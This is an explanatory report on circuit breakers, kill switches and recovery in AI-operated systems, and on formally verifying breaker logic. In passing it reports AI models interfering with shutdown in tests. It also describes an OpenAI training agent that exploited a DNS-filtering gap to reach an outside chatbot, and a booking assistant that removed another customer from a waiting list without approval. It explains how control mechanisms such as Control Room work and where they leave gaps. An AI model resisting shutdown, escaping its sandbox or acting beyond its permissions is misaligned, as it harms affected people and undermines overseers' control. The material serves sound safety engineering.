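# Automatic shutdown and recovery in AI-operated systems, and the formal verification of circuit breakers

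## Background: safe states, circuit breakers and what a proof says

A circuit breaker is a component that blocks further actions once something has gone wrong and controls when they may resume. Electrical engineers built the first ones to protect wiring, and software engineers adapted them to stop one failing service from causing failures in the programs that depend on it. Engineers now also put breakers around AI-operated systems, in which an AI model chooses actions that take effect. A breaker's logic is small enough for engineers to prove properties of it mathematically, which is far harder to do for the AI model. Every such proof has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds", so judging how much protection a verified breaker gives requires examining the assumptions at least as closely as the property.

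Breakers of this kind appear in three settings. The first is software agents, which are language models that work through a task step by step and call tools to search files, send messages or run commands. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes each call to the tool and returns the result, so a breaker in the harness can block the next call. The second is cloud operations, where an AI restarts servers, changes settings or rolls back a release, and a breaker can freeze further changes. The third is learned controllers, often neural networks, that steer a vehicle or an aircraft. The machine keeps moving even if the next command is blocked, so the breaker has to hand control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust.

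### Faults, failures and safe states

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, and later work still builds on its definitions. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error. Suppose a configuration file holds the wrong folder name. This fault can lie dormant for months. When a cleanup agent reads the file, the program has a wrong target in memory, which is an error. When the agent deletes the wrong folder, the service has failed.

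A breaker counts failures, or at best errors, because it cannot observe faults directly. Its designer hopes that the count is a good guide to the underlying faults. Avižienis and colleagues note that a detector can raise an alarm when nothing has failed, or stay silent when something has. In a breaker, these become a false trip, which stops a healthy system, and a missed trip.

The right response to a trip depends on whether the system has a safe state to go to. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that car engineers used the relevant terms in overlapping and partly contradictory ways, and proposed its own definitions. It defines a safe state as one in which the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A system is fail-safe if, when a fault occurs, it stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined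 condition that keeps it in a safe state. It is fail-operational if it stays safe and keeps working at no less than its normal performance. A fail-degraded system is between the two because it stays safe and keeps working, but below normal performance, like a car that can still drive home at reduced speed.

They also put this in symbols. For a combination of faults *f*, the operability *o(f)* is 1 if the system is safe and working, 0 if it is safe and not working, and −1 otherwise. Fail-safe means *o(f)* = 0. If *o(f)* = 1, the system is either fail-operational or fail-degraded, depending on how its remaining performance compares with normal. Each label applies to a system under a particular combination of faults, so a single combination that the designers overlooked is enough to void the claim that a whole system is fail-safe.

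The label also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors. When motor A develops a fault, it applies no torque, so the motor by itself is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only some of it, the steering is fail-degraded at best.

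Koopman and Wagner observe in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges* that trains and elevators can simply stop. An aircraft has to keep working long enough to land at a diversion airport. Cars are somewhere in between. A stalled engine is often safe, but it is a serious problem when the driver is accelerating onto a highway with no shoulder. Software agents have the same problem, though it is less visible. Halting an agent between two searches is harmless, but halting it after it has removed customer records from one database and before it has written them to another leaves the records in neither, even if the program appears to have stopped cleanly.

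Designers must also choose what happens when the check itself fails. A bank vault should stay locked if its electronic lock loses power, which makes it fail-closed. A fire exit should unlock so that people can escape, which makes it fail-open. Similarly, when a harness needs a separate service to approve each tool call and that service is unreachable, a fail-closed harness blocks the call and a fail-open one lets it through. For circuit breakers, "open" and "closed" have the opposite meanings. An electrical circuit carries current when it is closed, so a *closed* breaker lets actions pass and an *open* one blocks them. A fail-closed breaker therefore switches to its open state when the check fails.

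### From the fuse box to three states

Thomas Edison described an early circuit breaker in an 1879 patent application. A fuse melts and has to be replaced, whereas someone can reset a breaker after it trips. Power companies later added the recloser, a breaker for overhead lines that restores the current automatically, since most faults on these lines (a lightning strike, a falling branch) clear quickly. According to *Reclose Blocking Automated*, a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a recloser may try to restore the current two or three times, typically within about 30 seconds, before it locks out and a crew has to come.

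Michael Nygard's 2007 book *Release It!* popularized the software circuit breaker. Oldwood (2014), in a review, describes it as a book about server-side rather than desktop systems. Nygard was arguing against the common habit of retrying a failed call immediately in a loop. In his lecture slides *Failure Comes in Flavors*, Nygard (2012) writes that faults cluster. Trouble with a remote machine or the network is likely to last minutes or even hours, so an immediate retry will almost certainly fail too. It also ties up the caller and adds load to a service that is already struggling.

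Nygard's breaker wraps the risky call and has three states. While it is closed, calls pass and it counts failures. A success resets the count to zero, and too many failures trip the breaker. While it is open, every call fails at once without reaching the service. After a cooldown it becomes half-open and lets one call through as a probe. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, notes that a household breaker stays off until someone resets it, while the software one can test whether the calls work again. In this respect Nygard's breaker is closer to a recloser, but it has no lockout and keeps probing for as long as the fault lasts.

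For example, an agent might look up support tickets through a tool, with a breaker that trips after three failures in a row and has a 30-second cooldown.

| Time | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A call fails; the count is 1 | Closed |
| 4 s | A call fails; the count is 2 | Closed |
| 9 s | A call fails; the count reaches 3 and the breaker trips | Open |
| 9–39 s | Every call gets an immediate error; none reaches the ticket system | Open |
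| 39 s | The cooldown ends | Half-open |
| 41 s | The next call goes through as the probe and succeeds; the count returns to 0 | Closed |
| 41 s, otherwise | The probe fails and a new cooldown runs until 71 s | Open |

If every second call in this example failed, the breaker would never trip, because each success resets the failure count. Fowler suggests tripping on a failure rate instead, say 50 percent, but a breaker that does this may also require a minimum number of calls. With the defaults that Microsoft (2025) lists for one such breaker, it measures the rate over 30 seconds, trips only if there were at least 100 calls in that time, and stays open for 5 seconds. An agent that makes a call every four or five seconds makes about seven in 30 seconds, so its breaker would never trip with these defaults.

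Designs also differ on how much evidence of recovery they require. Nygard's breaker closes after one successful probe. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, allows a limited number of trial calls and closes the breaker only after a set number succeed in a row. Limiting the traffic protects a recovering service, which might fail again under a flood of requests. Probes in an AI-operated system also need care because they are real actions, and although a trial lookup is harmless, a trial payment moves money. Microsoft's guide mentions an alternative, a health-check request that tests the service without repeating the original operation.

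A person operates a kill switch, which, unlike a breaker, has no cooldown or probe. Many systems have both. Fowler says operations staff should be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand, and Microsoft recommends a manual reset where recovery times vary widely. In 2024, researchers also gave the name "circuit breakers" to something different, a training technique that alters a model's internal representations to cut off harmful output.

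### What verification establishes

Testing checks how a program behaves on some inputs. Formal verification covers every possible run, though often of a mathematical description rather than of the program itself. It needs a model, which sets out the states the system can be in and the steps between them, and a property, which is a precise statement about the model's runs. An engineer then either checks exhaustively that the property holds or proves that it does. The AI inside the system may need very little modelling, because the engineer can let it choose any action at any moment and require the property to hold whatever it chooses.

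If time moves in whole seconds, a model of the breaker in the table has only 35 states: three closed (no failures so far, one, or two), thirty open (30 seconds left, 29, and so on down to 1) and two half-open (before the probe and during it).

A safety property rules out something bad. For this breaker it could be: while the breaker is open, no action reaches the ticket system. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that if the breaker is open and the fault has gone for good, the breaker eventually closes. Engineers write such statements in temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

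- Safety: □(open → no action passes)
- Liveness: □((open ∧ □ healthy) → ◇ closed)

A breaker needs both. One that jams open satisfies the safety property perfectly and is useless.

The breaker in the table does not satisfy the liveness property as stated. The probe is an ordinary call, so if the agent gives up on the ticket system and never calls it again, the breaker stays half-open forever. To prove the property, the engineer has to assume that calls keep arriving. Many assumptions enter proofs this way, to rule out a run that would otherwise violate the property. Whether such an assumption is reasonable depends on how agents behave, which can't be determined by working on the breaker.

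Model checking is a computer search through every reachable state of the model. If a run breaks the property, the tool prints that run step by step. It would find the agent that stops calling. The search gets harder as the model grows, and ten independent breakers with 35 states each have about 2.8 quadrillion combined states. A probabilistic variant attaches rates to the steps and computes quantities such as the expected running time. *Model-Based Analysis of Microservice Resiliency Patterns*, by Mendonça, Aderaldo and colleagues, applies this variant to breakers.

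A solver can check a property without listing the states one by one. An engineer writes "some input breaks the property" as a logical formula, and the solver searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every case the formula covers. This method suits rules over large ranges of numbers, such as a spending limit. Often, though, the formula covers only runs up to a certain length, so the result doesn't apply to longer ones.

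A deductive proof derives a claim from the system's rules, as in mathematics, and a program can check each step of the proof. Take the claim that a closed breaker with a threshold of N failures always has a failure count below N. The count starts at 0, so the claim holds at the start. A success resets the count to 0. A failure adds 1, and if this brings the count to N, the breaker leaves the closed state. The claim therefore holds after every step, and the proof covers every N at once, whereas a model checker would ordinarily check one N at a time. Deductive proof is laborious because someone has to find a claim that every step preserves.

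None of these methods helps if it is applied to the wrong property. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as having failed if its specification described the task badly, even when the service meets that specification.

### Five assumptions

A proof about a breaker usually needs five things to be true that it does not itself establish.

1. The trip signal is true. Nygard contrasts well-behaved errors, such as a refused connection, with "wicked" ones: a server that accepts the connection and then sends one byte per second, or replies with the wrong web page. A breaker that counts only error codes can record the wrong page as a success. In vehicles the signal may come from perception, and there Koopman and Wagner think it exceedingly hard to get a pedestrian detector down to, say, one serious miss in ten million hours without an unacceptable number of stops at empty crosswalks.

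2. Every action passes through the breaker. If an agent can reach the same database from a command line that the harness does not guard, a proof about the guarded route is correct and beside the point. Koopman and Wagner warn of "sneak paths" in vehicles, where critical and non-critical functions often share a network or a computer.

3. The running code matches the model. Nygard calls the handling of simultaneous calls "very tricky", and a call that began before the trip may well return after it. Even short code goes wrong: Fowler's article thanks a reader for finding a bug in its example breaker, which is a few dozen lines long.

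4. The safe state is safe in the situation at hand. Stolte and colleagues stress that nobody can judge this from the system alone. An automated car that pulls over after a fault relies on other road users to adapt to it. They add that the "minimal risk condition", a term in automotive standards for the condition a vehicle reaches when it cannot complete its trip, is not necessarily safe, since the risk may still be above the accepted threshold.

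5. Recovery does not create a new fault. A recloser that restores power while a fallen tree lies across the wires can cause a spark or flame, and EPRI's *Reclose Blocking* notes that the risk of wildfire returns with each attempt. California utilities therefore block automatic reclosing in some rural areas during the fire season. After a fault the line stays dead until a crew has checked for fire and restores the power by hand.

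## Documented designs: what trips, who trips it and how work resumes

Design documents show what engineers intend a breaker to do, including which signal trips it, what it cuts off, what keeps running and who may restart the work. Most of these details depend on whether the stop comes from the model, the harness or a process outside both. The documents are weak evidence of how well a breaker works, since a guide can include a recommended threshold of 50 percent errors without any data on how many healthy systems that would stop.

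### When the model stops itself

The simplest design relies only on the model's instructions. A developer specifies there when the model should stop, and the model then declines to continue, asks a person or ends the task. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) included this approach in interim advice published on August 20, 2026. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC wants organizations to write down the "red lines" an agent must not cross, and to tell the agent which actions it may take and when to seek approval.

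When the model itself acts as the circuit breaker, the signal is whatever it detects, and the threshold is an instruction such as "ask before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed". A breaker that counts errors would miss this case, because a changed account number produces no error. Once the model stops, it makes no further tool calls, but anything it started earlier keeps running, such as a background script or a second agent working on part of the task. The person who answers the model's question also resets the breaker, perhaps just by typing "yes".

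When a model decides whether to stop itself, the component that may have gone wrong is also the one making the decision. The NCSC warns that agents can take instructions literally or in unexpected ways, and The Hans India's *AI Shutdown Failure* reported that models have sometimes interfered with shutdown in tests. Designers therefore do not rely on the model's decision alone. A proof cannot rely on it either, because a model that is free to choose any action may never choose to stop. Experiments can measure how often models quit when they should, but cannot guarantee that they will.

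A developer can keep the model's own caution as a useful signal but enforce the rule in the harness. For example, if the harness holds every payment to a new account until a person approves it, the model's caution is an additional safeguard.

### When the harness stops it

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes design guidance for agents. Its *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends a separate breaker for every external service an agent depends on, including those that have never caused an incident. In its example, the breaker trips when half the calls in a 60-second window fail, or after five timeouts in a row. This stops calls to that tool only, so the agent can still reason and use its other tools. After 30 seconds the breaker sends a probe, and it resets itself if the probe succeeds.

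These numbers would need adjusting for most agents. AWS's example has no minimum number of calls, unlike the Microsoft defaults described earlier, so one failure out of two calls in a minute would trip it. The timeout rule is slow for an agent working alone. If each call takes 30 seconds to time out, five in a row take two and a half minutes.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests storing the breaker's state in a fast database that every agent can read. If the agents also pool their failure counts, five of them calling a dead service at once would trip the breaker after 30 seconds, and a sixth agent would not need to call it. But one agent that keeps sending malformed requests can then trip the breaker for all the others even though the tool is working. The database can also fail, so the developer has to choose between fail-closed and fail-open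 for that case too.

A breaker that trips on failed tool calls won't stop an agent from deleting 400 wrong files if every call succeeds. Harnesses can therefore also limit a task's number of steps, running time or cost.

Such limits are easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose a task has a limit of $20 and has spent $19.50 when the agent launches ten searches at once, each costing up to $0.30. If the harness adds up costs only when results come back, all ten searches go ahead and the total can reach $22.50. To hold the limit, the harness has to reserve money before each call. It allows a call with maximum cost *c* only if

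*s* + *r* + *c* ≤ *L*

where *s* is the amount already spent, *r* is the amount reserved for calls still running, and *L* is the limit. Here just one search would go ahead. The harness must also check and reserve in a single indivisible step, or two simultaneous calls could both claim the last 50 cents. An engineer can prove that this rule never exceeds the limit, on the assumption that *c* really is the most a call can cost.

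A harness can also trip on repetition, for instance after three identical calls with identical results. This catches some agents stuck in a loop, but it misses an agent that rewords the same failed search each time. It also trips falsely on an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished.

Limits on steps or spending usually have no cooldown, since waiting does not restore the steps or money already used. When the task reaches the limit, it ends, possibly halfway through a change, and a person has to raise the limit or start the task again.

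### When a separate process stops it

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC warned organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, because these can fail or be bypassed. An agent may also discover weaknesses in the controls around it. The NCSC therefore recommends running agents separately from their supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model, and making named people responsible for the agents.

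It also wants organizations to be able to "pull the plug" at once, as quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. That can mean cutting the agent's network access, its connection to the model, or both. Without the model, the agent cannot choose any new actions, but a script it has already launched may keep sending data until someone cuts its network access as well.

OpenAI has built a halt of this kind for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

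1. A job registers with Control Room and receives an ID, which links it to an approved safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is acceptably safe).
2. The job attaches this ID to each request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the ID as stopped.
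5. The engine refuses the job's next request. The job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model.

The ID also makes this a gate at the start, since a job must register before it can use a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

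*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the engines because many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often, whereas only a few uniform routes lead to the models. A stop on those routes works even if a job's code is broken, provided that every request passes through the check. To test this assumption, OpenAI continuously searches for engines that someone has started without Control Room, by accident or on purpose, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

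Control Room is fail-closed, so the engines refuse all requests while it is down. This rule is short enough for engineers to check exhaustively. But one fault in Control Room can stop research across the company, so OpenAI is accepting the risk of a very large false trip to avoid failing to trip when needed.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached. There are too many requests to look up each permission afresh, so a job can continue briefly on an outdated permission. At 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, a model could write 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for quite a few tool calls. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

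The clock starts only when Control Room receives the order, and deciding to give the order can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

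OpenAI fell short of this in September, before it announced Control Room. An agent in training used a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to reach an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the missing automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Thirty-five seconds is about 0.4 percent of that delay, and a proof that Control Room always carries out a stop order would not cover the rest.

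Staff decide when work resumes after a halt like this, with no timer or probe involved. After a July 2026 security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored limited code execution, and staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Many were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also describes the 35-second halt, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. It treats every safeguard as one layer among several, because any may fail.

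The law has begun to cover stopping AI systems too. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Where appropriate, people must also be able to halt such a system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to do this. The Act does not define a safe state for, say, an agent halfway through moving customer records. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases to as late as December 2027. In the United States, lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep.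 Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). By early December, Congress had not passed any of the major bills on frontier AI.

### How work resumes

AWS argues that manual recovery scales poorly and can turn routine trouble into an incident, so it favors automatic recovery wherever possible. It lists halting the whole workflow when a tool fails as a mistake. The NCSC, by contrast, wants an immediate halt. The two mostly have different faults in mind. Giving the agent another route is sensible when a tool has broken, but an agent that has itself gone wrong should not get one. An error count often doesn't show which fault has occurred, so the choice of recovery method depends on a guess about the cause.

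The mildest method is to retry with growing delays. Before retry number *n*, the harness waits for a random time between zero and *b* × 2^(*n*−1) seconds, up to some maximum. If *b* is 1, the longest waits before the first four retries are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The randomness keeps a hundred agents that lost the same service at the same moment from all retrying together. AWS advises setting the policy separately for each tool, since a brief network fault may clear but a retired service will not come back. Retries also count toward the breaker's failure limit. If each call gets three retries, one failed call can produce four timeouts, and the first timeout of the next call trips a breaker set to trip at five.

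If retries of the main tool fail, the harness can fall back to a second tool, then to a reduced service and finally to a person, in a sequence AWS describes. AWS recommends keeping this order in a central list of tools, so that developers do not have to change it in every agent. The model can also have a fallback, usually a smaller model. AWS also recommends telling users when quality drops, because otherwise they may trust a worse answer as much as a good one.

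To resume a long task after a crash, an agent needs a checkpoint, a saved record of what it has finished. If the harness sends an email and crashes before saving that fact, the restarted agent sends the email again. If it saves "sent" first and crashes before sending, nobody gets the email. A well-designed harness records that it is about to send the email, sends it, and then records the result. After a crash, these records at least show which action may or may not have been completed.

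Rollback restores an earlier state, such as the previous version of a program or yesterday's copy of a database. It works only on things the organization controls. Rolling back the agent's own records can do harm, because it may erase the only evidence that the agent sent something to the outside world.

Once an action has had effects outside the system, the only remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. A refund compensates for a payment, for example, though both appear on the statement and the bank may keep a fee. AWS recommends workflow software that records each completed step and can run compensating actions when a later step fails. A compensating action can also fail, so it needs its own retries and, if those fail, a person to take over.

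An agent cannot compensate for some of its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that was trying to reserve classes through a gym's booking system. It removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the change. Protection against such actions has to come beforehand, through an approval step or by not giving the agent access at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, suggests also considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all.

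Undoing a mistake correctly is itself hard, and experiments have tested how well agents do it. AWS advises teams to set a target recovery time for each kind of failure and to rehearse recovery every quarter by injecting faults into a test system. One reason it gives is that recovery methods that work separately can fail when combined.

### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It has an invoice for $1,200, and the harness waits up to ten seconds for the bank to reply.

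| Time | What happens | What the harness knows | What the bank has recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness sends the payment request | Waiting | Nothing yet |
| 1 s | The bank accepts the payment, but its reply gets lost | Waiting | One payment |
| 10 s | The harness stops waiting and the breaker counts a failure | Timed out | One payment |
| 12 s | A supervisor halts the agent | Timed out | One payment |
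| 1 hour | The supervisor restarts the agent, which finds the invoice still unpaid and tries again | Success | Two payments |

The halt at 12 seconds works as designed and stops the agent from making another call. But the payment is already recorded in the bank's system, and the bank doesn't know about the halt. Even a halt at 2 seconds would have been too late to stop the payment. Cancelling it would take a separate request, which the bank may refuse if the money has already moved.

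After a timeout, the harness can't determine whether the supplier was paid, because the request, the payment or the reply could have been lost. Treating the timeout as a failure and retrying can lead to a second payment, but never retrying leaves the supplier unpaid whenever the request was lost.

The usual remedy is a unique request key, called an idempotency key. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a random identifier for the payment, saves it and sends it with the request. The bank stores the key with the payment. When the agent tries again an hour later, the harness sends the same key. If the bank has the key on file, it returns the original result without moving any money. If the first request never arrived, the bank makes the payment. In the notation used earlier, the safety property is □(*p(k)* ≤ 1), where *p(k)* is the number of payments the bank has made under key *k*.

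The property holds only under several conditions:

- The key must belong to the payment and not to the attempt. A harness that creates a new key for each retry gets no protection, and neither does one that leaves the key to the model, which may write the second request from scratch.
- The key must survive a crash or a rollback on the agent's side.
- The bank must save the key and the payment in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both appear to be the first.
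- The bank must keep the key for as long as a retry might come. If it deletes keys after 24 hours and the breaker stays open over a weekend, Monday's retry is a new payment.

The key also makes probing safer. If the half-open breaker probes by resending the timed-out request with its original key, the worst result is the payment the company already wanted to make.

The key does not work across banks, however. Suppose the first bank's breaker trips after the timeout and the harness follows its fallback chain to a second payment provider. That provider has no record of the key, so it pays the $1,200 again. The breaker, the key and the fallback chain have all worked as designed, but the supplier has received $2,400. To prevent this, the harness has to find out whether the first bank made the payment before sending it through another provider. If the first bank is unreachable, the payment has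 to wait.

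## Exhaustive checks of the breaker's own logic

Each time an agent tries to make a call, the breaker decides whether to let it through. The decision depends on the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open), whether the cooldown has elapsed, and whether the breaker is still waiting for the result of a probe. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases, few enough to list.

| State | Cooldown elapsed? | Probe in flight? | Decision |
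|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | Permit |
| Closed | No | Yes | Permit |
| Closed | Yes | No | Permit |
| Closed | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Open | No | No | Refuse |
| Open | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Open | Yes | No | Permit |
| Open | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Half-open | No | No | Permit |
| Half-open | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Half-open | Yes | No | Permit |
| Half-open | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

This breaker stays open after the cooldown ends until the next call arrives. That call switches it to half-open and becomes the probe, so an open breaker can permit a call. A proof over all inputs also covers combinations that should never occur, such as a closed breaker with a probe in flight.

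Let *s* be the state, *c* the statement that the cooldown has elapsed, *p* the statement that a probe is in flight, and *d* the decision. The table satisfies four properties:

1. During the cooldown, an open breaker refuses every call: (*s* = open ∧ ¬*c*) → *d* = refuse.
2. An open breaker permits a call only after the cooldown: (*s* = open ∧ *d* = permit) → *c*.
3. A half-open breaker with a probe in flight refuses a second one: (*s* = half-open ∧ *p*) → *d* = refuse.
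4. A permit occurs only when the breaker is closed, open after its cooldown, or half-open with no probe in flight: *d* = permit → (*s* = closed ∨ (*s* = open ∧ *c*) ∨ (*s* = half-open ∧ ¬*p*)).

Property 2 restates property 1 in reverse, and property 4 implies the other three, so the list reduces to property 4. That rule only restricts permits, so a breaker that never trips and one that jams open both satisfy it.

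### A proof about production code

Wojtak, Gajewski and Cerny (2025), in *Vision*, found little formal verification of application code in microservices, the small separate programs that make up many cloud services. One exception involving a breaker is the Unfireable Safety Kernel, which its developers described in June 2026. This open-source Rust program runs separately from an AI agent and must authorize the agent's actions. The software that requests this authorization has a breaker on its connection to the kernel. If the kernel doesn't respond, that software blocks the action, so an open breaker halts the agent.

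The developers moved the breaker's decision into a small function with no access to a clock or a network. The production code computes the two yes-or-no inputs and passes them to this function. The developers used Kani, a model checker for Rust, to prove that the function has the four properties above. Because they checked the same function that runs in production, there is no separate model to keep in sync with the code.

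Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, describe how this works. The engineer writes a short program called a harness, which resembles an ordinary test except that its inputs stand for every possible value. Kani then has a solver look for an input that breaks the property. For property 3, the formula is in essence

*d* = *f*(*s*, *c*, *p*) ∧ *s* = half-open ∧ *p* ∧ *d* = permit

where *f* is the function as written in the code. If a programmer had forgotten to check for a probe in flight, the solver would return a half-open breaker with a probe in flight as a counterexample. For the kernel's function it found none.

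Loops make such checks much harder, because Kani has to unroll every iteration. Delmas and colleagues ran Kani on a function from Amazon's Firecracker software that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The function needs at most 93 iterations, but the check had not finished after an hour. A breaker's decision needs no loop, so Kani can check it exhaustively.

With only twelve cases, an ordinary test can also cover all of them, and the kernel's developers wrote one for people who don't have Kani installed. Kani is more useful when the inputs include numbers. If the function also took a 32-bit failure count, there would be about 52 billion cases.

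An engineer can also tell Kani to assume something about the inputs. Delmas and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make a proof vacuous. If no input satisfies the assumption, the proof succeeds whatever the code does.

### A second proof, over a model

The developers also wanted a proof about the kernel's wider logic, so they built a symbolic model of it and used the solver Z3. They print the theorem as

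∀σ: (gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ)) → (allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ))

Here σ is any state of the model, and a transport error is a failure to communicate with the kernel. Read literally, the formula means that whenever the gate is "ok" and the configuration is fail-closed, the decision is "allow" and there is no transport error. Z3 proved it by searching for a state that satisfies the left side but not the right, and finding none.

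What the theorem establishes depends on what "gate_ok" means. If it means that the gate lets the action through, the theorem gives the desired guarantee that nothing gets through without an approval and a working connection. If it means that the gate is working properly, the theorem oddly implies that a working gate approves every request. The first reading fits the developers' purpose better. Even then, the theorem does not cover a system configured to fail open, or whether the kernel was right to approve the action. It also leaves out the breaker's state, the cooldown and the probe, so it can't replace the four Kani proofs.

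An "if" statement is automatically true when its condition never holds. To rule this out, the developers ran a second query, in which Z3 confirmed that the model can reach a fail-open configuration. This shows that the model does not simply build in the fail-closed setting, but it does not show that any state satisfies both gate_ok and fail_closed_config. If no state does, the theorem is vacuous. The direct test is to have Z3 search for such a state. The developers also report non-vacuity proofs for individual gates, which may settle the question.

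### The clock, the lock and the surrounding code

Kani checks the function but not the code that computes its inputs in production. Suppose a breaker trips at 9 seconds with a 30-second cooldown, and at 12 seconds the computer corrects its clock forward by a minute. Code that relies on that clock will calculate that the cooldown has elapsed. The function will handle that input correctly, but it will permit a call 27 seconds too early. A monotonic clock avoids this because no one can set it forward or back.

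Simultaneous calls are a harder problem. Two calls can both read "no probe in flight" before either has recorded that it is the probe. The function returns the right answer for the inputs each call read, but two probes go out. To prevent this, the breaker must read the inputs, decide, and record the probe as one indivisible step, usually by holding a lock that makes other calls wait. The Kani proofs do not cover the lock. According to its documentation, Kani verifies only sequential code.

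The four properties also do not cover the rest of the breaker's work, such as counting failures and deciding when to trip. The kernel's developers list as an open question whether the breaker still correctly detects, under very heavy load, if it can reach the kernel.

Their own checks after release show how much can go wrong around a proved function. They first wrote the kernel in Python. Before replacing it with the Rust version, they sent 1,000 generated requests to both and found that all the signed replies matched byte by byte, excluding four fields, such as timestamps, that have to differ.

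After release, the developers added a stricter daily check, which replays 570 requests against the running Rust program and the separate Python service that handles its policy. The first run found nine divergences from the expected behavior. An earlier check, which tested only a sample of requests with each code change, had missed all nine. The divergences involved malformed requests, repeated registrations, the order of checks, the reasons given for decisions, and the decisions themselves. The developers attributed them to faults in the code that receives requests, outdated expected answers, and bugs in the Rust logic. The divergences don't contradict the four Kani proofs, which cover one function and not the code that parses requests or applies the policy.

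### Two probes at once

Suppose a programmer removes the in-flight flag from the breaker in the earlier ticket example. The cooldown ends at 39 seconds, and at 41 seconds a call arrives and becomes the probe. A fifth of a second later, while the probe is still running, the agent makes another call. The breaker is half-open and has no record of the first probe, so it lets the second call through. This run breaks the safety property □(*n* ≤ 1), where *n* is the number of probes in flight. If the agent had 40 searches waiting, the breaker would let all 40 through to a service that may barely have recovered.

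Kani would catch this change, because property 3 would fail. Version 2.14 of Apache Camel, an open-source framework for connecting software systems, had a breaker like this, with no limit on how many calls could test the service once the breaker was half-open. A user asked for a limit of one thread (one of the strands of work a program can run in parallel), but the project closed the request as "Won't Fix".

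A breaker that limits probe calls can still exceed the limit. Lightrun's *CircuitBreaker permits more calls then expected when switching from OPEN to HALF_OPEN* reproduces a 2021 bug report about Resilience4j, a breaker library for Java. The user set a limit of one probe and a cooldown of ten seconds, and started ten threads. When the cooldown ended, all ten calls went through in the same millisecond.

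The user traced the bug to a few lines of code. Each thread checked that the cooldown was over, tried to switch the breaker to half-open, and then reported that its call could go ahead, even if the switch failed. Only one of the ten threads could make the switch. The table correctly gives "permit" for an open breaker after its cooldown, but the other nine threads used that answer when the breaker was already half-open. The maintainers released a fix in June 2021.

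### Calls left over from before the trip

A larger model can include the threads as well as the breaker. Hakamian, Klinaku and colleagues built one in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and the steps between them, in *Planning for Software System Recovery by Knowing Design Limitations of Cloud-native Patterns* (2022). Their model records whether each thread has permission to make a call, the breaker's state when it gave that permission, and how the service replied. They required that the number of calls made while the breaker is half-open never exceed the limit on probes.

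They ran the model checker on a small case, with two threads and a limit of one. Within seconds it found a run that breaks the requirement:

1. While the breaker is closed, thread A gets permission to call but does not call yet.
2. The breaker trips, and later becomes half-open.
3. Thread B gets permission to send the probe.
4. Both threads call the service, which receives two calls where the limit was one.

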